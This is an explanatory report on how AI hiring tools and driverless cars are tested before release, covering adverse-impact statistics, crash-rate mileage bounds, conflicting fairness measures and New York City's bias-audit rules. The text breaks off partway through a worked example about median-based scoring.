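# Testing AI hiring tools and driverless cars before they are deployed

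## Hiring tools, driverless cars and what testing before release means

Pre-deployment testing is any check that a developer, buyer or regulator makes before a system, or a new version of it, is used on the public. It matters for AI hiring tools, which score, sort or rank job applicants, because a faulty tool can shut qualified people out of work. It also matters for automated driving systems, which drive cars on public roads without a human driver, because a faulty system can injure or kill people. Companies test both before release, and in many places the law requires some form of proof. The two kinds of harm leave very different evidence, so the products are hard to test in different ways.

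### What hiring tools do

Experts told the California Civil Rights Council (2024), which writes the state's civil rights regulations, that algorithmic tools are common in recruiting, résumé screening and the analysis of interviews. It is less clear how common they are. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 90% for US employers that use any algorithm to screen or rank applicants. A survey of 1,725 people for *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) measured how often individuals use AI, and found that 36.3% used it for human resources work every week or every day, while 26.2% never did. The 90% figure covers any algorithm and doesn't measure how often employers use it, so it is weak evidence of how often AI, in the narrower sense, decides who gets an interview.

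The oldest and simplest tools score résumés by looking for set terms, such as a degree or a programming language. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read a résumé in almost any style, extract the applicant's skills and work history, and judge them against the employer's requirements. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tried six ways of asking for that judgment: a pass or fail, a grade on an ordered scale, a numerical score, a checklist of separate qualifications, a choice between two résumés, and a ranking of a whole list. Numerical scores generally separated stronger from weaker qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers did. When a model chose between two résumés, the order in which they appeared affected its choice. Roy and colleagues therefore judge readiness for use by the whole configured system, including its prompts and screening rules,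 and not by the language model alone. On this view, an employer that rewrites the prompt needs to test the system again.

Other tools start with a video or a game instead of a résumé. In a video assessment, applicants record answers to set questions and software scores them. In a game-based assessment, they play short online games. Bommasani and colleagues describe how one vendor, pymetrics, used 16 games to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its own database. The model then gave each new applicant a score between 0 and 1. In the standard setup, a score above 0.5 meant "recommend" and a score below it meant "do not recommend". Employers typically rejected applicants in the second group without a person reviewing them.

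A model built this way measures how much an applicant resembles the people who already hold the job, which may not be a good guide to who would do it well. If the current staff are mostly men, the resemblance can include traits that have more to do with sex than with the work. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) justifies the state's new rules on automated hiring partly with the example of a tool that rejects women because it mimics a male-dominated workforce.

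### What an automated driving system does

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task for a sustained period. That task covers steering, braking, accelerating, and watching and responding to the road, but not choosing the destination. The definition comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 1 the system helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, but a human is still driving in each case. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* describes a Level 2 traffic jam assistant that keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance while the driver watches the road, ready to take over at any moment.

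SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) counts only Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems (ADS). A Level 3 system does all the driving under limited conditions, but a person must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system doesn't need a person to take over within its limits, so a driverless taxi can run with nobody in the front seat. A Level 5 system can drive wherever and whenever a competent human could. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* points out that the levels describe features, not whole vehicles. A single car may have a Level 3 feature for motorways and offer only Level 2 help in town.

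A driverless car's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which its makers designed it to work. ANSI (2018), the US standards institute, lists geography, traffic, speed and type of roadway among the possible restrictions, and weather is another. The ODD matters for testing because a result holds only for the conditions the test covered. A million safe miles on dry, wide streets are little evidence of how the car will drive in snow. A company that extends its service to a new city, or to motorways, has new conditions to test even if it has not changed the software.

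### Who bears the risk

A driverless car's errors can affect pedestrians, cyclists and nearby drivers as well as its passengers, but only the passengers chose to get in. Job applicants are more like the pedestrians, because the employer chooses the hiring tool, usually from an outside vendor. An applicant who dislikes the tool can do little except apply elsewhere, and even that may not help, since several employers may buy from the same vendor. Bommasani and colleagues report that pymetrics kept the results of an applicant's games on file and used them again if the same person applied to another client within 330 days.

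In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Charlotte Burrows (2026) warns that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces US law on job discrimination.

### Verification and validation

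Engineers divide testing into verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether it does what its real use requires. Suppose a specification requires a car to stop for any adult who steps onto a marked crossing. Engineers can verify this with a dummy on a test track. They need validation to find out whether the specification covers what happens on real streets, where people also cross between parked cars, fall over or push bicycles. A system can pass every verification test and still be dangerous because its specification left something out.

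The same gap exists in hiring. A vendor like pymetrics can verify that its model reliably separates a client's current employees from random profiles. Validating the model requires showing that the people it recommends do the job better than those it rejects.

US employment law uses the word "validity" more narrowly. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, federal rules from 1978, employers can use three kinds of evidence that a test is valid (EEOC, 2024). They can show that scores on the test predict performance at work, that the test contains a fair sample of the job's tasks, or that it measures a trait that matters for success in the job. The first kind is the most direct and often the hardest to get, because it requires performance data on people with a range of scores, and employers mostly hire people with high scores.

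### Adverse impact and the four-fifths rule

An employer who turns down applicants because they are Black or because they are women discriminates intentionally. Adverse impact, also called disparate impact, occurs when a procedure that is neutral on its face selects a substantially lower share of one protected group than of others, whether or not anyone meant it to. The idea entered US law in 1971 through *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because neither requirement was significantly related to job performance and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. The distinction matters for AI because a statistical model has no intentions, and its developers may not have meant to discriminate.

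The usual measure of adverse impact is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that a tool or employer advances. Under the four-fifths rule, the EEOC and other federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

In the pymetrics data, Bommasani and colleagues found that the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants across all positions, the highest rate among the four groups they list, and 52.5% of those from Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 52.5 ÷ 58.3, or about 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold. It would have fallen below 0.8 only if the selection rate for Black applicants had been under 46.6%. However, US guidance applies the test job by job, so this pooled figure cannot show that any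 particular position passes.

The ratio alone can also mislead when numbers are small. Suppose a tool advances 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women. The impact ratio is 0.7, but a difference of three people could easily be luck. Analysts therefore add a significance test. Where s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate for both groups together, they calculate:

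z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

If z is 1.96 or more, chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, no more than about one time in twenty. Here z is only 0.96. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the ratio is still 0.7, but z rises to 3.0 and chance becomes a poor explanation. The Guidelines treat the one-fifth threshold as a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and practically, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers or if special recruiting has made the pool of applicants unusual.

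A low impact ratio does not by itself decide a discrimination case. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the complainant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity.

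How strict the second step should be is now in dispute. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), issued in June by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concludes that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. It mainly argues that holding employers liable for unequal results, regardless of likely intent, pushes them to make decisions by race to protect themselves. It cites New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others and the city feared a lawsuit. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that doing so was itself discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel reads the law as requiring an employer to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and as presuming that aptitude tests are related to the job. Burrows holds that any screening device should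 be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. If the law presumes that a tool is job-related, an employer has much less reason to pay for a study to find out.

The opinion does not change Title VII or end private lawsuits and state-law claims, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes. The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines, but the law firm Seyfarth advised employers in July that they remain in force until the agency finishes rescinding them (*EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Even if the Guidelines are rescinded, the impact ratio is likely to remain in use because it is easy to calculate and auditors already use it.

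### Three legal models

Laws on testing before release mostly follow one of three models. The first is a mandated audit, in which someone independent must assess a tool before a company may use it. New York City's Local Law 144 (2021) requires employers to obtain a bias audit, which checks for group disparities, before they use an automated employment decision tool (AEDT). The law applies this term to software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates and substantially assists or replaces human judgment. The auditor is independent but not necessarily a public official. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) classes the New York arrangement as external auditing, in which the organisation under audit hires the auditor. The second model is self-certification, which US law uses for vehicles. The maker declares that its vehicle meets federal safety standards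 and may sell it without prior government approval, though regulators can check afterwards. The third is type approval, which the European Union uses for cars. An authority must approve a vehicle design before anyone sells or uses it. None of these models guarantees a good test, since even a strict authority can enforce a standard that leaves out the main danger.

### Rare crashes and hidden rejections

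A serious crash is hard to miss because it leaves damage and often injuries, and investigators can usually reconstruct what the car did from its sensor records. But serious crashes are rare, which makes testing difficult. Suppose human drivers in some city have one serious crash in every 10 million miles, and a company tests its cars there for a million miles. If its system is exactly as safe as a human driver, the company has about a 90% chance of seeing no serious crash. If its system crashes twice as often, the chance is still about 82%. The company can therefore learn almost nothing about which system it has from a million miles without a serious crash.

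By contrast, a hiring tool can reject many capable people without anyone noticing. The average pymetrics position drew 2,404 applications, and the models declined to recommend 41.8% of applications on average, or roughly 1,000 for a typical position. Nobody knows how many of those people would have done the job well. If one in ten would have, then a single position produced about 100 rejections of capable people, none of which would be recorded as errors. The employer sees only how its hires perform. Most applicants for most jobs are rejected, and they rarely learn why.

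Some of those 100 would have lost out under any method, because an employer with a few vacancies has to turn good people away. A rejection is wrongful when the tool passes someone over for a reason unconnected with the work. That is hard to establish for an individual applicant, and group statistics only partly help. For example, a tool that chose applicants by coin toss would have impact ratios close to 1, given enough applicants, but no validity.

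Testers in both fields therefore look for substitutes for the outcome they cannot observe. They can use statistical theory to work out how many miles or applications they would need to support a given claim. In hiring, auditors compare selection rates in past records, and researchers send in matched applications that differ only in a cue such as the name. Matched applications can reveal unequal treatment even when no one knows who would have been the better employee. Engineers test driverless cars in dangerous situations staged in simulation and on test tracks, rather than waiting for those situations to occur on the road. Researchers also watch how people behave when they work alongside an AI system, and companies assemble their evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. After release, checks on whether companies obeyed the rules, records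 of tools and cars in service, and investigations of individual failures can all show where the earlier tests went wrong. Each kind of evidence should be judged by how a dangerous car or an unfair hiring tool could still pass.

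## What statistics say about how much testing is enough

Testers of driverless cars and hiring tools count events, such as crashes or selections, and infer an underlying rate from the count. To support a given claim statistically, they need a minimum number of miles or applicants. Careful engineering doesn't lower that minimum, which depends mainly on how rare the event is and how small a difference the tester wants to detect.

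### Zero crashes in n miles

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of a crash in every mile, and what happens in one mile does not affect the next. Its chance of driving n miles without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees a clean record wants to know how high p could still be. By convention, the tester rules out any value of p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest value left satisfies:

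(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is very small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper bound on the crash rate is about 3/n. After 3 million miles without a crash, a company can claim with 95% confidence that its cars crash no more than once per million miles.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were worse than the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the car has a 95% probability of being safe.

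Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial suffered. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule also works for a subgroup of patients, such as an age group, if n counts only the people in that subgroup. The same applies to driving conditions. If only 30,000 of those 3 million crash-free miles were in heavy rain, the bound for heavy rain is one crash per 10,000 miles, which is 100 times weaker than the bound for all the miles together.

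### How far a driverless car would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to road deaths. Crashes on US roads killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, a company would need:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles without a death

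A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Driverless taxi companies now cover such distances much faster, but they do so after release, while carrying members of the public.

The answer has barely changed since. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, estimates a fatality rate of 1.10 for 2025, which gives 272 million miles (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026). NHTSA's newest figure, for January to June 2026, is 1.02 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*). That would raise the requirement to 294 million miles, although the rate is usually lower in the first half of the year than in the second.

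A test that requires zero deaths will also often fail cars that are safer than human drivers. A system exactly as safe as the average human driver has a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. One that is twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one that is ten times as safe has a 74% chance. If one death occurs, the company needs about 435 million miles in total, with no second death, to support the same claim. It should also commit to its rule in advance. If it plans to stop at 275 million miles when nobody has died, but to continue to 435 million when one person has, a car only as safe as the average human driver gets two chances to pass, and the probability of wrongly approving it rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

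A clean record only puts a ceiling on the rate. To estimate the rate itself to within 20%, a company has to observe about (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96 deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that takes 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a car is better than human drivers is harder still when the improvement is modest. If λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the lower rate of the car, Kalra and Paddock calculate:

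n = λ₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (λ₀ − λ₁)]²

The 1.645 sets a 5% limit on the risk of approving a car that is no safer than a human driver. The 0.842 gives the test 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. For a car that is 20% safer, the test requires more than 11 billion miles. Over that distance, the expected number of deaths is about 124 at the human rate and 99 at the improved rate, and chance can easily hide a difference of 25. With only 5 billion miles, a real 20% improvement would go undetected half the time. For a 5% improvement, the requirement rises to 215 billion miles, because the difference between the two rates is squared in the formula's denominator.

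Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so they need far fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock give these figures, all at 95% confidence:

| What the company wants to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human, with no events in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate estimated to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
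| Rate 20% better than human, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A company could therefore establish its crash rate within a few years, but deaths may not follow the same pattern. A system could avoid nearly all the small bumps that human drivers have in car parks and still, very rarely, fail to recognise a person lying in the road. The human figures for minor crashes are also less reliable, because many drivers never report them. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that would raise the human crash rate from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles. If a company records every scrape and compares its crash rate with the reported human rate, its cars will look worse than they are.

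### What the mileage figures assume

The calculation assumes that the car doesn't change during testing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts miles as support for a reliability claim only if the same version of the software drove them. But companies update their software while they test, so the system that drives the 275 millionth mile may be very different from the one that drove the first. A company that restarts its count with every update may never reach the total, but if it keeps counting, it assumes that no update made the car worse.

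The test roads must also resemble those where the car will be used, and the human death rate must come from similar roads. NHTSA's estimates for 2025 range from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. A car would need to drive about 637 million miles without a death to meet the Rhode Island benchmark, and about 188 million to meet New Mexico's. A company that tests on safer roads and compares itself with the national average gets an easier test. The benchmark also changes over time. The US rate was 1.73 in 1994, and it rose from 1.11 in 2019 to 1.38 in 2021 before falling again.

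Finally, the 3/n bound assumes that each mile is a separate test. A hundred cars that repeat the same loop every day may drive a million miles but test only a few streets, and summer driving won't reveal a flaw that appears only in low winter sun. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) deals with an assessor who doubts that successive miles are independent. When miles resemble one another, a long clean record is weaker evidence than the bound implies. Deaths aren't independent either, because one crash can kill several people.

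### Starting with other evidence

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a mailing-list exchange in which the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini argues that Kalra and Paddock's conclusion holds when the only evidence is the distance a car has driven without an accident. Companies usually have other evidence, such as simulations or checks on a simple backup system that can stop the car. Strigini and the rest of Zhao's team worked out how much road testing such evidence could replace.

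An assessor might start out 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver. For the other 10%, the method makes the most pessimistic assumption, that the car is only just worse than a human, because that would be hard to detect. Over 69 million miles, the very safe car would almost certainly have no deaths, while the worse car would have a 47% chance of none. Driving that far without a death therefore roughly doubles the odds in favour of the safe car, from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, which raises the assessor's confidence to 95%. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million miles to reach the same level, far more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

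All of the saving comes from the initial 90% confidence, which a company has an incentive to overstate. Prior confidence also matters after an update or a move to a new city. Zhao and colleagues consider a company that has driven its 69 million miles and then changes the software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full. If the assessor is 99% confident, the new version needs about 19 million death-free miles of its own. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the original test, because the assessor had strong reason to trust the old design but has only moderate reason to trust the change.

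Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, report that there is no widely accepted amount of road testing. A draft standard suggests that Level 3 systems need about as much real-world driving as current Level 2 systems, even though the usual Level 2 calculation would give an impossibly long distance at higher levels. An existing standard, ISO 21448, includes an example for automatic emergency braking, where the danger is that the car brakes for no reason and is hit from behind. The example makes testing manageable by counting needless braking, which is more common than the collisions it causes. It requires needless braking to be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. This criterion is cautious in one respect, since most needless braking does not end in a collision.

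Betschinske and colleagues also reviewed proposals for shortening road tests. They found gaps in all of them and no method that could fully replace driving on real roads. Continental, a car-parts supplier that would gain from shorter tests, funded the work, which makes the negative finding somewhat more credible. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent proposal, makes dangerous moments more frequent in simulated traffic and then corrects for the added frequency.

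### How many applicants an audit needs

Hiring tools make so many decisions that auditors can often get large samples quickly. They can also use the 3/n bound, which takes much less work here than driving 275 million miles. Suppose an employer interviews 60 people chosen at random from the 1,000 or so whom a tool rejected for one job, and finds none who could do the work. The share of capable people among those rejected could still be as high as 3/60, or 5%, which is about 50 people.

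Most audits compare selection rates instead and check the gap with the two-proportion z-test. Suppose a tool selects 15 of 40 applicants from one group and 100 of 200 from another. The rates are 37.5% and 50%, so the impact ratio is 0.75 and the tool fails the four-fifths rule. Over both groups, it selects 115 of 240 applicants, or 47.9%. The test gives:

z = (0.50 − 0.375) ÷ √[0.479 × 0.521 × (1/40 + 1/200)] = 0.125 ÷ 0.0865 ≈ 1.4

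This is below the usual threshold of 1.96. A tool that treated both groups alike would produce a gap this large about one time in seven. But the result doesn't show that the tool is fair, because the data fit any true impact ratio from about 0.49 to 1.15, which includes both severe disparity and none. An employer who reports "no significant difference" here has too little data to show fairness, just as a company that reports no deaths after a million miles has too little data to show that its cars are safe.

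Now suppose a tool selects 45% of 5,000 applicants from one group and 50% of 10,000 from another. The impact ratio is 0.90, comfortably above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. Yet z = 0.05 ÷ 0.00866, or about 5.8, and chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a hundred million tries. The true ratio is probably between 0.87 and 0.93. The disparity is real even though the tool passes the rule, and the tool selected 250 fewer people from the smaller group than it would have at the other group's rate.

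An audit needs far more applicants when the job is more selective. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between selection rates of 50% and 40%, an auditor needs about 390 applicants in each group. If the rates are 5% and 4%, the impact ratio is still 0.8, but the auditor needs about 6,750 in each group. Audits are therefore weakest for the most competitive jobs, much as road tests are weakest for deaths, because the events being counted are rare.

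### Many comparisons and false alarms

An auditor usually makes more than one comparison. If each has a 5% risk of a false alarm, 20 independent comparisons have a 64% chance of producing at least one, even if the tool treats every group alike. The impact ratio makes false alarms more likely because it compares each group with the one that has the highest selection rate. With four equally large groups and identical true selection rates, the gap between the highest and lowest observed rates reaches z = 1.96, the usual 5% threshold, about 20% of the time. False alarms become routine if the auditor also splits each group by sex and repeats the comparisons for 50 jobs.

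The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For 20 comparisons, the threshold for z rises from 1.96 to about 3.0. This keeps false alarms rare but makes it easier for an unfair tool to pass, especially if the groups are small. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. An auditor ranks the comparisons from the smallest p-value to the largest, where a p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large by chance alone. With m comparisons, the auditor finds the last one whose p-value is at most 5% × k/m, where k is its position in the ranking, and flags it and all those before it. On average, no more than about 5% of the flags should then be false.

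Bommasani and colleagues tested 772 positions in the pymetrics data one at a time and, before any correction, found adverse impact against Black applicants in 136 of them, or 17.6%. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction reduced the share to 10.6%. If no position had a real disparity, a 5% false-alarm rate would have flagged about 39 positions, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. For Hispanic applicants, the share fell from 6.1% to 0.8%, and chance could account for most of the original flags. The positions that the correction removed may still be unfair, so an auditor could test them again with new applicants.

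### Why fairness measures conflict

Even a gap that is certainly real does not show whether a tool is unfair, because a fair tool might equalise any of several rates between groups. One is the selection rate. Another is the share of capable applicants whom the tool selects. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) gives the formula for the gap between groups in this share, called the "equal opportunity difference". An auditor could also compare the share of selected applicants who turn out to be capable, or the false positive rate, which is the share of applicants without the needed ability whom the tool selects.

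These measures cannot all agree when groups differ in their share of capable applicants, except in special cases such as a perfect tool. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a version of this for numerical scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They showed that a tool can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal shares of capable people or the tool predicts perfectly: a given score means the same chance of success in every group, the average score of capable people is the same in every group, and so is the average score of people who are not capable.

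Alexandra Chouldechova proved a similar result for yes-or-no decisions in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Let b be the share of a group that is capable, t the share of those capable people whom the tool selects, and v the share of its selections that are right. Then:

false positive rate = [b ÷ (1 − b)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × t

If two groups have the same t and v but different b, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool makes no wrong selections or selects nobody who is capable.

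Take two groups of 100 applicants, with 60 capable people in group A and 40 in group B. Tool 1 finds 75% of the capable people in each group, and 75% of its selections are right. It selects 60 people from A, of whom 45 are capable, and 40 from B, of whom 30 are capable. That leaves 15 wrong selections among the 40 people in A who are not capable, and 10 among the 60 in B. Tool 2 equalises the error rates instead, and Tool 3 selects the same number from each group:

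| | Tool 1 (A / B) | Tool 2 (A / B) | Tool 3 (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People selected | 60 / 40 | 55 / 45 | 50 / 50 |
| Impact ratio for B | 0.67 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Capable applicants selected | 75% / 75% | 75% / 75% | 67% / 88% |
| Selections that are right | 75% / 75% | 82% / 67% | 80% / 70% |
| False positive rate | 37.5% / 16.7% | 25% / 25% | 25% / 25% |

Tool 1 fails the four-fifths rule, although capable applicants have the same chance of being selected in either group. A perfect tool would also fail, since it would select 60 people from A and 40 from B. Tool 3 has an ideal impact ratio, but it rejects a third of the capable people in A and only an eighth of those in B. An audit that reports only impact ratios would rank Tool 3 first. Each tool selects 100 people, of whom 75 are capable, so an employer that cared only about how many of its selections were right would have no reason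 to prefer any of the three.

### When measured ability may be biased

A common reply is that bias may have produced the figures of 60 and 40. Employers can't observe capability directly, so they infer it from supervisors' ratings, past promotions or test scores, and a prejudiced supervisor can give a capable employee low ratings. Suppose group B really has 60 capable people too, but the records wrongly list 20 of them as not capable. Tool 1 selects one in six of the people in B who are listed as not capable, so it would select about 3 of those 20. In total it would select about 33 of the 60 capable people in B, or 56%, compared with 75% in A. The audit would wrongly show that the tool treats capable applicants in both groups equally.

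Barach's tests show how hard it is to separate merit from group membership in real data. One test used US census records and treated an income above $50,000 as a decision to advance a candidate. Before any model was involved, 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women in the records had such an income. Barach treated education, weekly hours and type of employer as legitimate signs of merit, and corrected the decisions that sex, race or age had changed. The impact ratio improved considerably but stayed below 0.8, because these signs of merit were correlated with the protected traits. This is indirect evidence about hiring, since the records contain no hiring decisions. The correlation also cannot show how much of the gap comes from discrimination.

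The reply is an objection to the records, not to the mathematics, which applies to whatever shares of capable people the records contain. The strength of the objection depends on why those shares differ between groups. If supervisors misjudged people, better measurement would shrink the difference and reduce the conflict between the measures. But if unequal schooling left fewer people in one group with a skill the job needs now, the records could be accurate even though the cause was unjust. Better measurement would not help then, and people can reasonably disagree about how much of the remedy an employer is responsible for. Employers can at least check for misjudgment by having people mark work samples without knowing who produced them, then comparing the marks with the supervisors' ratings.

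## Bias audits based on records of past applicants

Employers rarely have reliable data on which applicants could have done the job, so New York City's audit law relies on selection rates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, set out the calculations in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The rules took effect in July 2023, and the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still directs employers to them. An auditor needs each past applicant's sex, race or ethnicity, and the decision or score the tool gave them.

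### Whose records the auditor uses

An employer may not use a tool whose last audit is more than a year old. The audit should normally use historical data, which are records from employers' real use of the tool. An auditor can pool records from several employers, and an employer can rely on the result if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. DCWP's FAQ *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) adds that the employers whose records are pooled need not have hired for the same type of job. It also doesn't require the records to cover a particular period or region, but the published summary should explain any such limit on them.

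Pooling records from different jobs can hide serious disparities. Suppose a tool advances 30 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants for one job, and 50 of 100 Black applicants and 30 of 100 white applicants for another. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.6, but in the pooled records 80 of 200 applicants in each group advance, so the ratio is 1. Readers of an audit usually can't check for this. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 New York audits they could find up to November 2024. In 62% of them, they could not identify the job the employer used the tool for, and they often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to contain results from the same analyses.

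Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for Eticas, a firm that sells audits and audit software, raise similar doubts in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. The mix of groups in some published audits made them suspect that the data did not come from New York, and they want the law to require records from the previous 12 months of hiring relevant to the city. They are right that the data can be old or come from elsewhere, but they go too far in writing that companies can use any dataset, since the rules require historical data when there is enough of it.

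An employer with too few records may use test data, meaning any data other than records of real use. In DCWP's examples, an employer with three years of ample records may not use test data, but an employment agency with only six months of records may. The summary must explain why the audit didn't use historical data and where the test data came from. However, DCWP sets no requirements for the test data and lets the auditor decide how few records are too few. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of audit reports used test data. Some of these audits are not evidence of how a tool treats real people, because the auditors produced applicants' scores with a random number generator or used test data that gave every group the same selection rate.

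### Calculating the impact ratios

For a tool that advances or rejects applicants, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. If the tool sorts people into types, such as leadership styles, the auditor repeats the calculation for each type. These figures come from DCWP's own example of a résumé-screening tool:

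| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.98 |
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

In the full example, women and every racial group have ratios above 0.8. The only ratio below 0.8 is in the combined categories, where Native American or Alaska Native women have a ratio of 0.79. That group had only 17 people, and selecting one more of them would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

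An auditor may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. These 17 women are 0.7% of the applicants in the combined table, so the auditor could omit the only ratio in the example that fails the four-fifths rule. The summary would still have to give their number, their selection rate and the reason for the omission, so a careful reader could work out the ratio. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to abolish the 2% option because it removes groups that are often the most vulnerable to bias. By their census figures, Native American and Alaska Native women make up about 0.1% of New Yorkers. Publishing the ratio for the 17 women would make a possible problem easier to see, but the auditor would need more years of records to know whether the problem was real.

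The figures for Black applicants have the opposite problem. Their ratio of 0.84 passes, but the gap between them and white applicants has a z of 2.6, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The rules do not require the auditor to run a significance test.

Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, always for a racial or combined category and never for sex alone. They note that an earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), found 96% of individual ratios above 0.8. The two results are compatible because one audit can contain many ratios. If each of the 23 ratios in DCWP's example had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of such audits would contain at least one that did. Both studies cover only employers that publish an audit, and *Null Compliance* found reports from just 18 of the 391 employers it checked.

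### Scoring tools and the median

Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose a cutoff. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's "scoring rate", the share of its members who score above that median. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group. This allows a single audit to serve employers with different cutoffs, but it matches how an employer uses the tool only if the employer advances about half of its applicants.

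Take two groups of equal size whose scores form bell curves with the same spread, and whose averages are 0.2 standard deviations apart. The overall median lies halfway between the averages, 0.1 standard deviations from each. If Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average, then:

ratio at the median = Φ(−0.1) ÷ Φ(0.1) = 0.460 ÷ 0.540 ≈ 0.85

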